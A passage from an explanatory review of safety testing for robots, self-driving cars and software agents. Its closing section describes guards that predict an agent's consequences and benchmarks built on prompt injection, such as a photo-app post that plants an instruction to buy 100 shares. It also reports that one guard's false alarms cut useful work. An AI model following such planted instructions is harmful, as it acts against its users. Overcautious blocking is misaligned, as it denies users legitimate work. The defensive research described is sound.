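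Computing time also mattered, because the sophisticated planner needs many predictions for each decision. Constant velocity takes about a thousandth of a second per prediction, and a more complex network called HiVT takes 24 thousandths. In real time, constant velocity had a driving score of 0.753, the highest of the eight predictors, and HiVT scored 0.616. When the team slowed the simulated traffic to a thirtieth of real speed, so that every predictor had time to finish, constant velocity scored 0.761 and HiVT scored 0.753. Nearly all of constant velocity's advantage over HiVT therefore came from its speed. Faster hardware would reduce that advantage, although a monitor on a cheap microcontroller might still depend on it.

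The driving score averages safety, speed and smoothness. It counts how often the car was within a metre of someone else instead of counting crashes, because collisions were rare with the sophisticated planner. A monitor could score well and still miss a rare event, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

Bouzidi and colleagues also found that a predictor's accuracy was a poor guide to how well a planner would drive with it. A network with 86% fewer parameters than its full-size version was slightly less accurate on recorded data, but the contingency planner drove better with it than with any other predictor they tested. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a review, likewise concludes that scores on recordings are often poor proxies for performance in use. Bouzidi and colleagues found that a simple planner drove badly when its forecasts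 jumped from one moment to the next, while Tran and colleagues found only a weak correlation between steady forecasts and driving performance. The two groups used different planners, which may explain the difference.

An experiment with real people had a similar result. In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023), a self-balancing robot crossed a 3.6 by 4.5 m space while one or three people walked through it. Some participants walked normally, some ignored the robot, and some suddenly turned back. S-GAN with 20 guesses predicted people's movements more accurately than constant velocity in all three conditions. When participants walked normally, its average error was 0.26 m, against 0.39 m for constant velocity. But the robot's closest distance to people and its time to reach the goal did not differ statistically significantly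 between the two predictors.

With only 10 or 20 trials per method in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Participants also said informally that the robot felt safer and more predictable with S-GAN. Poddar and colleagues suggest that the prediction errors, often close to a metre, were still too large for such a tight space, so a much better predictor might make a measurable difference.

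### The freezing robot

Assuming constant velocity can also make a robot far too cautious. Suppose three people walk abreast towards a robot in a corridor 3 m wide. Each person is 50 cm wide, the gaps between them are 50 cm, and the robot is 60 cm wide. The robot assumes everyone will keep walking straight, which leaves no gap wide enough, so it predicts a collision on every path forward and stops. But one of the outer people would probably move 20 cm towards the wall, and the robot could pass.

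Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the freezing robot problem in 2010. In a dense enough crowd, a planner that predicts each person's movement separately may find every path unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours. They argued that more accurate separate predictions would not solve the problem, because people in crowds avoid collisions by making room for one another. Wider margins around each person protect against sudden turns, but they close the remaining gaps and make freezing more likely.

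A designer can fix this without giving up constant-velocity forecasts. *Winding Through* (2021) attributes the freezing problem to the failure of constant-velocity models to represent cooperation. It also mentions the "reciprocal dance", in which a robot and a person keep stepping into each other's path. Its planner still forecasts people at constant velocity, but it chooses the robot's movements partly by how the robot and the people pass around one another. Poddar and colleagues report that this planner outperformed recent systems that learn to navigate directly from experience.

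Relying on others to make room is also risky. In interPlan, one rule-based planner changed lanes on the assumption that vehicles approaching from behind would brake, but some didn't, and the cars collided. People may not make room either. When Poddar and colleagues told a participant to walk straight ahead and leave all avoidance to the robot, constant-velocity prediction had an average error of 0.33 m, compared with 0.39 m for S-GAN with a single guess. A robot that expects cooperation therefore still needs enough room to stop for someone who doesn't make room for it.

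## Driving tests in replayed traffic and in traffic that reacts

Many driving simulators, including nuPlan's, start from a recording of real traffic. The tested car begins where the recorded car was but soon drives differently, so the tester has to decide how other road users will move. The simplest choice is log replay, a simplified world model in which they move as recorded and never react to the tested car.

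Replay is useful for testing because the traffic is real, nobody has to build a model of human drivers, and the same test always gives the same result. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) trained a driving network among a mixture of reacting and replayed vehicles, which worked better than training with either kind alone. They still tested it in pure replay, because a bad result in reactive traffic might come from flaws in the simulated drivers.

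Replayed traffic can make a test too hard because the recorded cars don't react to the tested car. For example, if the recorded car drove at 10 m/s with another car 12 m behind it at the same speed, and the tested car drives at 8 m/s instead, the car behind hits it after six seconds. Almost any real driver would have slowed down. Replay can also make a test too easy. If a driver in the recording slowed down to let the recorded car merge, the same gap opens for the tested car, however badly it approaches. Yadav and Meisen warn that a car trained in replay can learn to wait for gaps that are guaranteed to appear.

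### The same planners in both kinds of traffic

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured these effects by running four planners in replayed and in reactive traffic. The planners are neural networks that plan the car's path from camera images and, in one case, laser scans as well. The team rebuilt 55 recorded street scenes as 3D models so that a simulator could render new images as the car moved. Each planner drove each scene three times in each kind of traffic, once from the recorded starting state and twice from slightly altered ones, for up to 12 seconds each time. Four runs failed for technical reasons, which left 656 pairs of replayed and reactive runs.

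In the reactive version, each recorded vehicle keeps to its recorded path and speed until something blocks it. It then brakes according to a car-following rule and later catches up with its recorded timing. Recorded pedestrians repeat their movements in both versions, so the two versions differ only in how the vehicles behave. A collision counts as the tested car's fault unless it was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind.

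| Planner | Episodes with a collision the car caused: replay | Reactive | Episodes with a collision it did not cause: replay | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 28 | 32 | 50 | 1 |
| UniAD | 26 | 29 | 52 | 0 |
| GaussianFusion | 24 | 32 | 58 | 8 |
| VAD | 35 | 46 | 35 | 0 |
| All | 113 | 139 | 195 | 9 |

In replayed traffic, between 39% and 47% of each planner's episodes ended in a collision, mostly because a recorded vehicle drove into the tested car. Of the vehicle collisions that the tested car did not cause, 98% were rear-end collisions. Sudden braking explains few of these, since the car had braked harder than 4 m/s² in the preceding two seconds in only 6% of cases. In one typical episode, UniAD drove more slowly than the recorded driver, and the vehicle behind ran into it after 5.75 seconds. In reactive traffic, the same vehicle braked and the episode ran to its end.

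The reactive total of 9 may be too low, because the simulated drivers respond within a quarter of a second and never look away from the road. Li and colleagues also did not test whether their traffic matches real driving. Still, 9 is probably much closer to the truth than 195, since drivers don't usually run into a car just because it is going a little slowly.

According to the paper's abstract, replay also under-counts the collisions that the tested car causes, but the evidence for this is much weaker. These collisions rose for every planner, from 113 to 139 in total, but the increase of 4 percentage points was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2 to 10). The reactive version also adds vehicles when fewer than five are moving near the car, so even a real increase might come partly from denser traffic.

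The four planners ranked in the same order in replayed and reactive traffic, although the differences between adjacent planners were too small to be reliable. A company using replay alone would have picked the same planner, but it would have badly overestimated how often its car gets hit.

Results also depend on the type of reactive traffic. When the team replaced its traffic with just three vehicles following the car-following rule, about half of the episodes switched between collision and no collision, compared with only 5–6% when it repeated the test unchanged. UniAD's driving score rose from 0.44 to 0.59 in the sparser traffic, so readers learn little from "tested in reactive traffic" unless the tester also describes the traffic.

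### When the rendered images can be trusted

Once the tested car leaves the recorded path, its cameras need images from places where the recording car never was. The further it strays, the worse these images become, and eventually the planner may crash because of a flaw in the picture. Li and colleagues therefore attach a flag to every step of the simulation that marks whether the images are still good enough. They set the limits as follows:

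1. They run the planner's own object detector on images rendered at various sideways distances from the recorded path.
2. At each distance, they divide the detection score by the score on the path itself.
3. They take the largest distance up to which this ratio stays at 90% or more.
4. They trust a step if the car is within that distance and its heading is within 10° of the recorded one.

The limit was 3 m for UniAD and 2 m for VAD, because VAD kept 96% of its detection score at 2 m but only 88% at 3 m. The team could not read detections from the other two planners, so it applied UniAD's limit to them without calibration.

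Overall, 78% of steps were trusted. In reactive traffic, 64% of the collisions that the car caused happened in trusted steps, and the team attributes those to the planner. For VAD the share was 51%, so poor images may have contributed to nearly half of its collisions. Heading was the more common reason for losing trust. Depending on the planner, 35% to 68% of episodes left the trusted region at some point, typically after two to three seconds.

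The flag compares rendered images only with other rendered images, so it doesn't measure how closely they match real ones. In a separate test on the recorded path, UniAD's detection score was 0.38 with real images and 0.27 with rendered ones. A trusted step is therefore about as realistic as the simulation gets, but its images still differ noticeably from a real camera's.

Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RECAST*, show how much rendering can change a test result. They took nine recorded scenes, removed all the moving traffic except one car, and made that car cut in, approach head-on or stand still facing the tested car. A car reconstructed from a recording has good surfaces only on the sides the camera recorded, so these manoeuvres exposed missing and distorted parts. The planner avoided a collision in 12 of 54 runs. When the team gave the other car a complete body, generated from a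 single image, without changing its prescribed motion or the size of its collision box, the same planner avoided a collision in 34 of 54.

More than half of the collisions in the first set of runs disappeared when only the other car's appearance changed. Nobody has run these encounters with real cars, so 34 may also be wrong. But a tester who saw only the first result would have blamed the planner for faults in the pictures.

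### How realistic the reactions are

Reactive traffic replaces recorded behaviour with a model of drivers, and that model can be wrong too. In nuPlan's standard reactive mode, other vehicles stay in the centre of their lane and adjust their speed to whatever is ahead of them. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced some of them with vehicles controlled by a neural network that had learned from recorded driving. The network controls the vehicles most likely to interact with the tested car, and the rest repeat their recorded movements. These are scores out of 100 on a set of hard scenes:

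| What drives the tested car | Rule-following traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| The human driver's recorded path | 69 | 86 |
| PDM-Closed (rules, with constant-velocity forecasts) | 75 | 67 |
| Car-following rule | 62 | 57 |
| Diffusion-Planner (neural network) | 69 | 76 |
| PlanTF (neural network) | 60 | 73 |
| RasterModel (neural network) | 52 | 51 |

The first row is the most informative because a person drove that path in real traffic. Its score of 69 therefore probably reflects flaws in the simulated traffic. At one junction, a rule-based vehicle kept to the centre of its lane and cut into the tested car's path, while a vehicle controlled by a learned model adjusted its turn to avoid a conflict.

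Changing the traffic also reversed some rankings. PDM-Closed was 15 points ahead of PlanTF in rule-following traffic and 6 points behind it in learned traffic. Peng and colleagues conclude that learned traffic gives a fairer test. Their conclusion is partly convincing, because PDM-Closed contains the same car-following rule as the rule-following traffic and may have benefited from the match. But the neural networks may have a similar advantage in learned traffic, because they and the traffic both imitate recorded drivers. The test would not reveal a mistake that both had learned.

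*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested the traffic models themselves. It used 2,636 scenes in which the tested car departs from the recording, for example by stopping or turning a different way, and other vehicles have to respond. People checked by hand that reasonable driving could avoid a crash in these scenes. When the other vehicles replayed their recorded motion, one collided with the tested car in 83% of scenes. The team looked for scenes where replay would fail, so this figure does not estimate the collision rate in ordinary driving.

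Six learned traffic models did better than replay, but none was close to perfect. In these difficult scenes, other vehicles caused an average of 0.98 collisions with the tested car per scene under replay, 0.62 with the worst model and 0.14 with the best, or about one avoidable collision for every seven scenes.

Existing tests of traffic models largely miss this problem. They usually let the model control the tested car too and measure how closely the whole scene resembles the recording. In such a test, the model that had averaged 0.14 collisions averaged 0.01, because it could coordinate the tested car with the other vehicles. Closer resemblance to recorded driving also didn't guarantee better reactions. A model called MTR resembled the recordings less than another called CTG, but its vehicles caused less than a quarter as many collisions when they had to react to an independent car.

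### Tests that last four seconds

A short replay avoids many of these problems, because the tested car has little time to get far from the recorded one. *NAVSIM* (2024) is a widely used benchmark that uses short replays, and 143 teams entered its first competition. The planner receives real sensor data once and plans a path for the next four seconds. A simulated car then follows that path while the surrounding traffic repeats its recorded movements. The test renders no new images, so rendering errors cannot affect the planner. The scoring also ignores certain collisions in which another vehicle hits the car from behind, which removes most of the false collisions that Li and colleagues found.

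To find out whether such a short test is informative, the NAVSIM team scored 151 planners on it and also ran them in nuPlan for 15 seconds, replanning ten times a second. The traditional measure, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's, matched the long score less well than the short score did. The match changed little whether the other vehicles in the long simulation reacted to the planner or replayed recorded motion. Lengthening the short test from two seconds to eight improved the match, so stopping at four seconds loses information. The team warns that a high score does not guarantee good driving in a longer simulation, where small errors build up and other drivers respond. For this reason, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, groups the original NAVSIM with tests in which a planner gets no feedback from its actions.

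Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a second stage to recover some of that feedback:

1. Before any test, they render images from about a dozen positions around the place that the human driver reached after four seconds.
2. The planner drives the first four seconds from the real images, as before.
3. It then plans another four seconds from each of the prepared positions.
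4. The second-stage score is an average that gives most weight to the positions nearest to where the planner's first path ended. The final score is the product of the two stages.

A planner that drifts to the left in the first stage is judged mainly on how well it recovers from a position on the left. This version is no longer a pure replay, because other vehicles react through a car-following rule and only pedestrians and other non-vehicles repeat their recorded movements.

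Cao and colleagues compared the two-stage score with scores from full eight-second interactive simulations of 83 planners. It explained about 80% of the variation in the interactive scores (a correlation of 0.89), compared with 70% for a single-stage score (0.83). It needed 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 for the full simulation.

The second stage also exposed one camera-based planner's difficulty in recovering from unfamiliar positions. The planner scored 62 on the real images and 61 on rendered copies of the same views, but only 44 from the prepared positions. Rendering had almost no effect on the score, and most of the drop came from this difficulty. The result probably differs from *RECAST*'s because the prepared positions are at most 2 m to either side of the human driver's path, so the cameras see other cars from fairly familiar angles.

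A correlation of 0.89 is good enough for screening planners, but it doesn't show how safe any of them is. The 83 planners range from very crude to good, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve than it would be among good planners alone. The interactive simulation used as the standard also has rule-following traffic, with the faults that Peng and colleagues describe. Cao and colleagues do not claim that their score predicts performance on real roads. Some researchers now use both kinds of test. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) reports NAVSIM scores alongside results from HUGSIM, a simulator in which the planner keeps receiving new images as it drives.

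### Replay and the testing of safety monitors

The more sharply the tested car departs from the recording, the sooner a replay becomes unusable. In the example where another car follows 12 m behind, driving 2 m/s slower than in the recording leads to a collision after six seconds, so a four-second test is unaffected. If a safety monitor instead detects a danger ahead and brakes the car from 10 m/s at 6 m/s², the car stops within 8.3 m, and the replayed vehicle hits it two seconds after the braking began.

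Replay is therefore least reliable when a monitor intervenes. A correct intervention can end in a rear-end collision that a real driver would have avoided. Excusing every rear-end collision removes that error, but it also hides much of the harm from false alarms, because collisions caused by needless hard braking are excused too. A simulation with perfectly attentive drivers also understates this harm, since they always stop in time.

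Replay also hides failures that depend on how other drivers would have reacted, such as forcing into a gap that a real driver would have closed. We still don't know how often this happens, because the best measurement is the increase from 113 to 139 collisions, which may be due to chance. For now, replays of about four seconds are a reasonable way to compare planners that drive much like the recorded driver. Estimating crash rates and testing merging or emergency braking require traffic that reacts, preferably with some drivers who react late.

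## Experiments on real robots and test tracks

Tests on real machines include details that a simplified model leaves out, such as motor delays, uneven footing and imperfect sensors. Besides the drone and four-legged robot that Molnar and colleagues used, teams have tried safety filters on hopping robots, humanoids and robot arms. Motoring organisations also test emergency braking on closed tracks. Most of these experiments have 50 or fewer trials per condition, so small differences between results may be due to chance.

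### A one-legged hopping robot

*Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (December 2024), which rejects the safety proof's premise about speed errors, reports tests of a corrected filter on a robot called ARCHER. The robot hops on one sprung leg and tilts itself with three flywheels. Describing it fully takes 16 variables, but the filter's model has only two, which give the robot's position on the floor. The model also assumes that the robot can reach any commanded velocity instantly, while the real robot can change its velocity only when its foot is on the ground.

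ARCHER had to hop through a cluttered space to a target. With the ordinary filter, it broke the safety limit around the obstacles several times in one run. The team then added a margin δ to the filter's rule. Unlike the fixed margin η in the wall example, δ changes with the robot's state. To find δ, a program simulates the full robot a short time ahead, measures the worst breach of the rule, raises δ in proportion to that breach, and repeats. With this margin, the robot stayed within the limit for the whole run.

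The program could update δ only about five times a second, too slowly to follow the changes within a hop, so the team also trained a neural network on simulated hops to estimate δ directly, 100 times a second. The network's margin rises while the robot is in the air and falls when it lands. During training, the team varied the robot's centre of mass, which is uncertain on the real machine, and penalised too-small margins more heavily than too-large ones. The robot also stayed safe with the network.

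So a two-variable model can be good enough if the designer corrects for the physics it omits, and the designer can do most of that work before switching the robot on. But each filter was run only once, so the experiment doesn't show how often the corrected filter would fail.

### Dodging rolling balls

In *Layered Safety*, Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026) rolled balls at a four-legged robot (Go2) and a humanoid (G1). Their filters also assume that the robot reaches any commanded velocity at once. They forecast the surroundings by extrapolating the most recent change in the robot's map of obstacles.

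The team compared a predictive filter, which plans several steps ahead but updates slowly, with a real-time filter, which updates quickly but considers only the present. In a combined version, the real-time filter corrects the predictive filter's plan and adds a margin for speed errors. The table gives the share of trials in which the robot avoided every ball, apparently out of ten trials each.

| Robot and obstacles | Predictive | Real-time | Combined |
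|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, one ball at 1.0 m/s | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Go2, one ball at 1.5 m/s | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Go2, two balls at 1.0 m/s | 70% | 40% | 90% |
| Go2, three balls at 1.5 m/s | 70% | 50% | 80% |
| G1, one ball at 1.1 m/s | 60% | 100% | 100% |

A planner that only forbade overlap with obstacles, without a barrier function, failed all ten trials with the slow ball. Yamaguchi and colleagues blame the predictive filter's failures on its slow updates. The real-time filter failed because it started to move too late and because its model has no limit on the robot's speed, so a fast ball could require a dodge the robot couldn't perform. Combining the filters made up for much of this, although both still use the same simple model of the robot.

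These success rates also depend on an unusually good map, without which better planning would help little. When the team rolled a ball past the sensors and compared the maps with overhead video, a map made directly from the laser points covered only 11% of the occupied area. A standard map that accumulates evidence over time covered 25%, and the team's own method covered 98%.

### A filter that can upset a humanoid's balance

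A safety filter can also make a robot less safe. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, 2026) studies a common design in which a neural network called a tracker turns a reference motion, such as reaching forward, into joint commands. A separate filter then adjusts the commands to keep the body away from obstacles.

This filter has a fairly detailed model of the robot's body, but it doesn't predict how the tracker will react to a correction. The tracker, in turn, learned to balance without a filter. Mohnot and colleagues describe three mismatches that result:

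- Dynamics: the tracker learned in a world where the motors carried out its commands unchanged. In a simulation, the filter corrected the torso's path, and the robot then bent sharply forward and raised a knee, which didn't happen with the filter off. While the robot was recovering, its hand came close to another obstacle and the filter corrected the recovery too. Unexpected steps also make the filter's model less reliable, because the model depends on which feet are on the ground.
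- Objective: if the reference motion passes through an obstacle, the filter holds the hand back while the tracker keeps trying to reach forward. The two can work against each other until the robot shakes.
- Information: the tracker has no input for the obstacle's position. It proposes the same movement whether a ball is slightly to the left or slightly to the right of the hand's path, although the safe detours are in opposite directions.

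On a real G1, the team tested a reach whose reference motion entered a 32 cm safety sphere around a basketball. A motion-capture system, rather than the robot's own vision, supplied the ball's position. The filter was on in every trial. With a tracker based on TWIST2, operators had to use the emergency stop in five of ten trials because the robot thrashed.

The team then retrained the tracker with the filter on. They gave it the filter's description of the nearest constraint and a record of recent corrections, and penalised it for proposing commands that the filter had to correct. The retrained robot completed all ten trials, and the share of time it spent violating the safety limit fell from 47% to 8%. In simulation, the information helped more than the penalties. The share of time in violation was 19.3% after retraining with the filter alone, 15.5% with only the penalties added, 5.0% with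 only the information added and 1.7% with both.

The problem depends on the tracker. Another tracker, SONIC, needed no emergency stops before or after retraining. Its violation time fell only from 7.6% to 5.2%, and its average distance from the reference motion rose from 5.5 to 12.2 cm. There were no hardware trials with the filter off, so the evidence that the filter causes the instability comes mainly from the simulation.

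Still, the result qualifies one advantage of runtime assurance, that it works with any main controller. The Simplex architecture does have this advantage, because a verified backup takes over completely. A filter that only adjusts commands leaves the main controller responsible for balance, so a designer has to test the filter and controller together.

### Spilled sweets and toppled blocks

The filters above all maintain a safe distance, but many kinds of harm don't depend on distance. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter that uses camera images to predict failures such as spills. Like the planner in the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, it uses an image encoder and a learned world model. A value function, trained inside the world model, estimates whether the robot could still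 avoid a failure after the proposed action. If the value is too low, the filter substitutes an action chosen to avoid the failure. People define failure by labelling example images rather than by writing equations.

The team tested the filter on a robot arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, including 150 demonstrations of spilling. They also trained a deliberately poor controller on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. This controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs on its own and in 4 of 15 with the filter. In three of those four runs, it spilled a single sweet. A good controller spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

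In a simulated task, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The arm was allowed to touch and tilt the other blocks, so a collision check would have either forbidden useful contact or missed the danger. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share with a toppled block from 36% to 20%. In one recorded sequence, it classified the fall as unavoidable at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, although they weren't down until step 28.

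The filter can prevent only the failures that its world model predicts. It still worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder could recognise the similarity between the bags, but the world model had never learned how the stiffer ones move.

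Gaps in the training data can cause false alarms too. In a driving simulation, the team trained a world model on recordings in which the car never turned right. The filter then treated a position as unsafe if the only escape was a right turn. A filter is too cautious when its model hasn't learned what the machine can do, and it misses failures when the model hasn't learned how things can go wrong.

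### Dangers that the camera does not show

Kim and colleagues tested similar filters on the pan of wax and the opaque bottle of rice described earlier. They distinguish an estimation gap, where the sensors don't show whether harm is happening now, from a prediction gap, where the sensors show harm only once it happens. The wax task has an estimation gap because a colour camera can't measure temperature. The rice task has a prediction gap because the camera shows spilled rice but not the rice inside the bottle.

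The camera-only filter tended to intervene earlier than a filter with infrared images, but it usually failed to lift the pan because its fallback had not learned to do so. In one test sequence, the camera-only world model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating. Such false predictions of overheating made up 15% of all its test predictions, compared with 0.4% for the model with infrared images.

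Ordinary accuracy would have partly hidden this problem. Using camera images, a simple classifier correctly identified whether the wax was overheating 87% of the time, not far below the 97% it achieved with infrared images. But most of the images showed safe wax, so a classifier that always output "safe" would also score well. When Kim and colleagues weighted safe and unsafe cases equally, the classifier scored only 63% with camera images (guessing would score 50%) and 98% with infrared images.

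A designer can run this test before building a filter, but it doesn't reveal a prediction gap. The camera scored 99% on the rice task because spilled rice is easy to see. To find the gap, the designer has to run the world model forward and compare its predictions with what happened, especially in the sequences that ended in a spill.

### Emergency braking for vehicles

By December 2026, carmakers had put automatic emergency braking on nearly all new US vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes), according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). IIHS tests and rates these systems, and the American Automobile Association (AAA) also tests them.

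Automatic emergency braking now works well at town speeds for a car ahead in the same lane. Carey reports in *Out with the Old (Automatic Emergency Braking), In with the New* that 2024 models avoided every collision in AAA's tests at up to 35 mph (56 km/h), while models from 2017 and 2018 avoided 51%. AAA also tested the four newer cars at higher speeds. Three avoided the collision at 45 mph (72 km/h) and none did at 55 mph (89 km/h), according to AutoConnectedCar (2024). The US rule will require cars to avoid such collisions at up to 62 mph (100 km/h).

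A horizon that is too short could produce this pattern without any error in predicting the other car's movement. For example, with braking at 6 m/s², the two-second check described earlier stops a car from 45 mph with 6.5 m to spare, but at 55 mph it starts braking about a metre too late. If the brakes take half a second to act, the check also fails at 45 mph, but still works at 35 mph. The real systems may use other thresholds, and a camera that recognised the stationary car too late would cause the same failures.

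IIHS's results suggest that perception is only part of the explanation. AutoConnectedCar's *More Vehicles Safer with Collision Mitigation at Higher Speeds* (2025) reports that most of the lowest-rated vehicles slowed too little in IIHS's 37 mph (60 km/h) test, but many could still warn the driver of a car or lorry ahead. These systems had detected the obstacle, so the weakness was at least partly in when or how hard they braked. Motorcycles were a particular problem, and perception is the likelier cause there because a motorcycle in the same lane is much narrower than a car but no harder to predict.

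Carmakers can fix many of these faults. IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025) reports that 22 of the latest 30 vehicles earned a good or acceptable rating in the tougher test. Cargo vans and heavy pickups are behind, with marginal and poor ratings common in October 2026 (IIHS, 2026).

Crossing traffic is harder for automatic emergency braking to handle. Streetsblog USA (2022) reported that in AAA's 2022 tests, no car prevented a crash with a vehicle that turned left in front of it or crossed its path at a right angle. The newest tests show clear progress. According to Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026), four 2026 car models prevented collisions in standardised intersection tests, but three of them crashed when another vehicle turned into their path.

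The motion model probably explains much of that remaining gap. Until an oncoming car starts to turn, a constant-velocity forecast predicts that it will pass safely in the next lane. If it then turns at 6 m/s on a curve with a radius of 12 m, it moves 1.7 m sideways in about 1.1 seconds, enough to close the typical space between two cars in neighbouring lanes. A car travelling at 30 mph (48 km/h) covers 14.5 m in that time and needs 15 m to stop when braking at 6 m/s². Braking for every oncoming car that might turn would cause false alarms at most intersections. The tests don't isolate the cause, though, and the outline that the sensors detect also changes as a vehicle turns.

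### Emergency braking for pedestrians in reflective clothing

*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (IIHS, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of a perception failure. In each night-time trial, a dummy crossed at a right angle in front of one of three 2023 car models travelling at 25 mph (40 km/h). For each car, only the dummy's clothing and the lighting changed. The table shows the average share of speed that two of the cars lost when using low beams, both without road lighting and with the recommended 20 lux.

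| Dummy's clothing | Honda CR-V, unlit | Honda CR-V, 20 lux | Mazda CX-5, unlit | Mazda CX-5, 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 39% | 30% | 84% |
| White | 0% | 62% | 38% | 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 53% | 62% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Neither car slowed for the reflective strips, which resemble those on road workers' clothing. Drivers quickly recognise a person from strips that move with the limbs, but IIHS thinks the moving strips probably confused the cars' sensors. More light did not always help. The Honda slowed by 95% for white clothing at 10 lux but by only 62% at 20 lux.

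A better forecast of the dummy's path would not have prevented these failures, because the path was the same in every trial. The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped in time in all but one trial, so the task was possible with 2023 technology.

AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) found a similar dependence on light in four 2024 and 2025 car models, also at 25 mph. The cars avoided 95% of daytime collisions when the dummy wore high-visibility clothing. At night, the same clothing helped some systems but made others fail to detect the dummy at all. Even so, cars avoided 60% of night-time collisions in 2025, up from none in AAA's 2019 tests.

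## Software agents guarded by predicted consequences

A predictive guardrail predicts the result of a software agent's proposed action before the computer carries it out, much as a collision check does for a robot arm. No equation describes what follows when an agent deletes a log or files a report, so a language model usually makes the prediction.

### From proposed action to decision

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to get a Python project running. The agent upgrades the computer's main copy of Python, and the project works. But other programs needed the old version, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the system. A guard that examines only the current step would probably approve the upgrade.

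Their guard, SafePred, works as follows:

1. Before the task, a language model turns written safety rules into a structured list. It adds a general rule that every action must serve the user's goal.
2. The agent proposes an action.
3. A second language model, the predictor, receives the action along with the task, the current screen in text form, the agent's plan, the rules and up to seven recent steps. It describes how the screen will change and how the action will affect the rest of the task.
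4. The predictor lists the rules that the action would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score.
5. If the score is at or below a threshold, the computer carries out the action. If not, the agent receives an explanation and a suggested alternative, revises its plan and proposes again, up to a set number of attempts.

The predictor writes a general judgement, such as whether the action creates an obstacle that nobody can undo. It doesn't simulate later steps one by one, because errors would accumulate. The check therefore has no fixed horizon, but it covers only the consequences that the language model happens to include.

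### SafePred's reported gains

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on an agent that used GPT-4o, with Qwen3-Max as the predictor. They used 100 tasks from two categories of the OS-Harm benchmark, planted instructions and the agent's own misbehaviour. Most of these tasks involved office, email and programming software. WASP has 84 web tasks in which an attacker planted instructions on the page. The table also includes HarmonyGuard, which checks only the current step.

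| Guard | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 55% | 63% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 93% | 76% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 98% | 98% |

Most of the improvement in safety came from having a guard at all. SafePred beat HarmonyGuard by six tasks on OS-Harm and four on WASP. It used about 248,000 tokens (units of text that a language model processes) per task on OS-Harm, compared with 159,000 for HarmonyGuard and 133,000 with no guard. Both guards roughly tripled the average running time.

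The evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm, its main purpose, is much weaker. Chen and colleagues identified 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, such as storing a password in plain text. The agent followed the rules in 41 of them without a guard and in all 44 with SafePred. With a simple safety prompt instead, the agent also followed the rules in all 44 but completed only one task.

The paper gives SafePred's completion rate on these 44 tasks as 35%, but that is its rate for all 100 tasks. The agent completed 24 of the other 56, so it completed 11 of the 44, or 25%. Without a guard, it completed 10. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks rarely represent delayed or cumulative harm, so a better test may show a larger benefit.

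### SeerGuard and refused tasks

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard for agents that operate a phone. The guard first screens the user's instruction. Then, before each tap or swipe, a model with 8 billion parameters predicts the next screen in words and labels the action safe or unsafe. If the label is unsafe, the guard ends the task instead of asking for another action.

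Screening the user's instruction is not enough, because the danger usually appears later. In 136 of the 150 high-risk tasks in the main test, the user's instruction is harmless. In one of these, the user asks the agent to check the latest post in a photo app, and the post contains an instruction to buy 100 shares.

Yu and colleagues report weighted scores that combine refusals and completions. The completion rates below follow from those scores.

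| Agent | High-risk tasks completed: no guard | With SeerGuard | Low-risk tasks completed: no guard | With SeerGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% | 13% | 92% | 65% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 46% | 16% | 93% | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% | 13% | 42% | 34% |

The guard prevented about two-thirds of the harmful completions, but with it the two stronger agents did about a quarter less useful work. Whether the benefit outweighs the loss depends on how often a user's tasks are dangerous. In this test 60% were high-risk, surely far more than on an ordinary phone.

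The false alarms are unsurprising given the model's accuracy. In a separate test on recorded phone sessions, the model flagged 81 of 102 unsafe sessions and about 41 of 102 safe ones. It answered 76% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen correctly, compared with 83% for people. Each check took about 1.7 seconds, but the average task with the Qwen agent still became slightly shorter because refusals end tasks early.

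### A small probabilistic model

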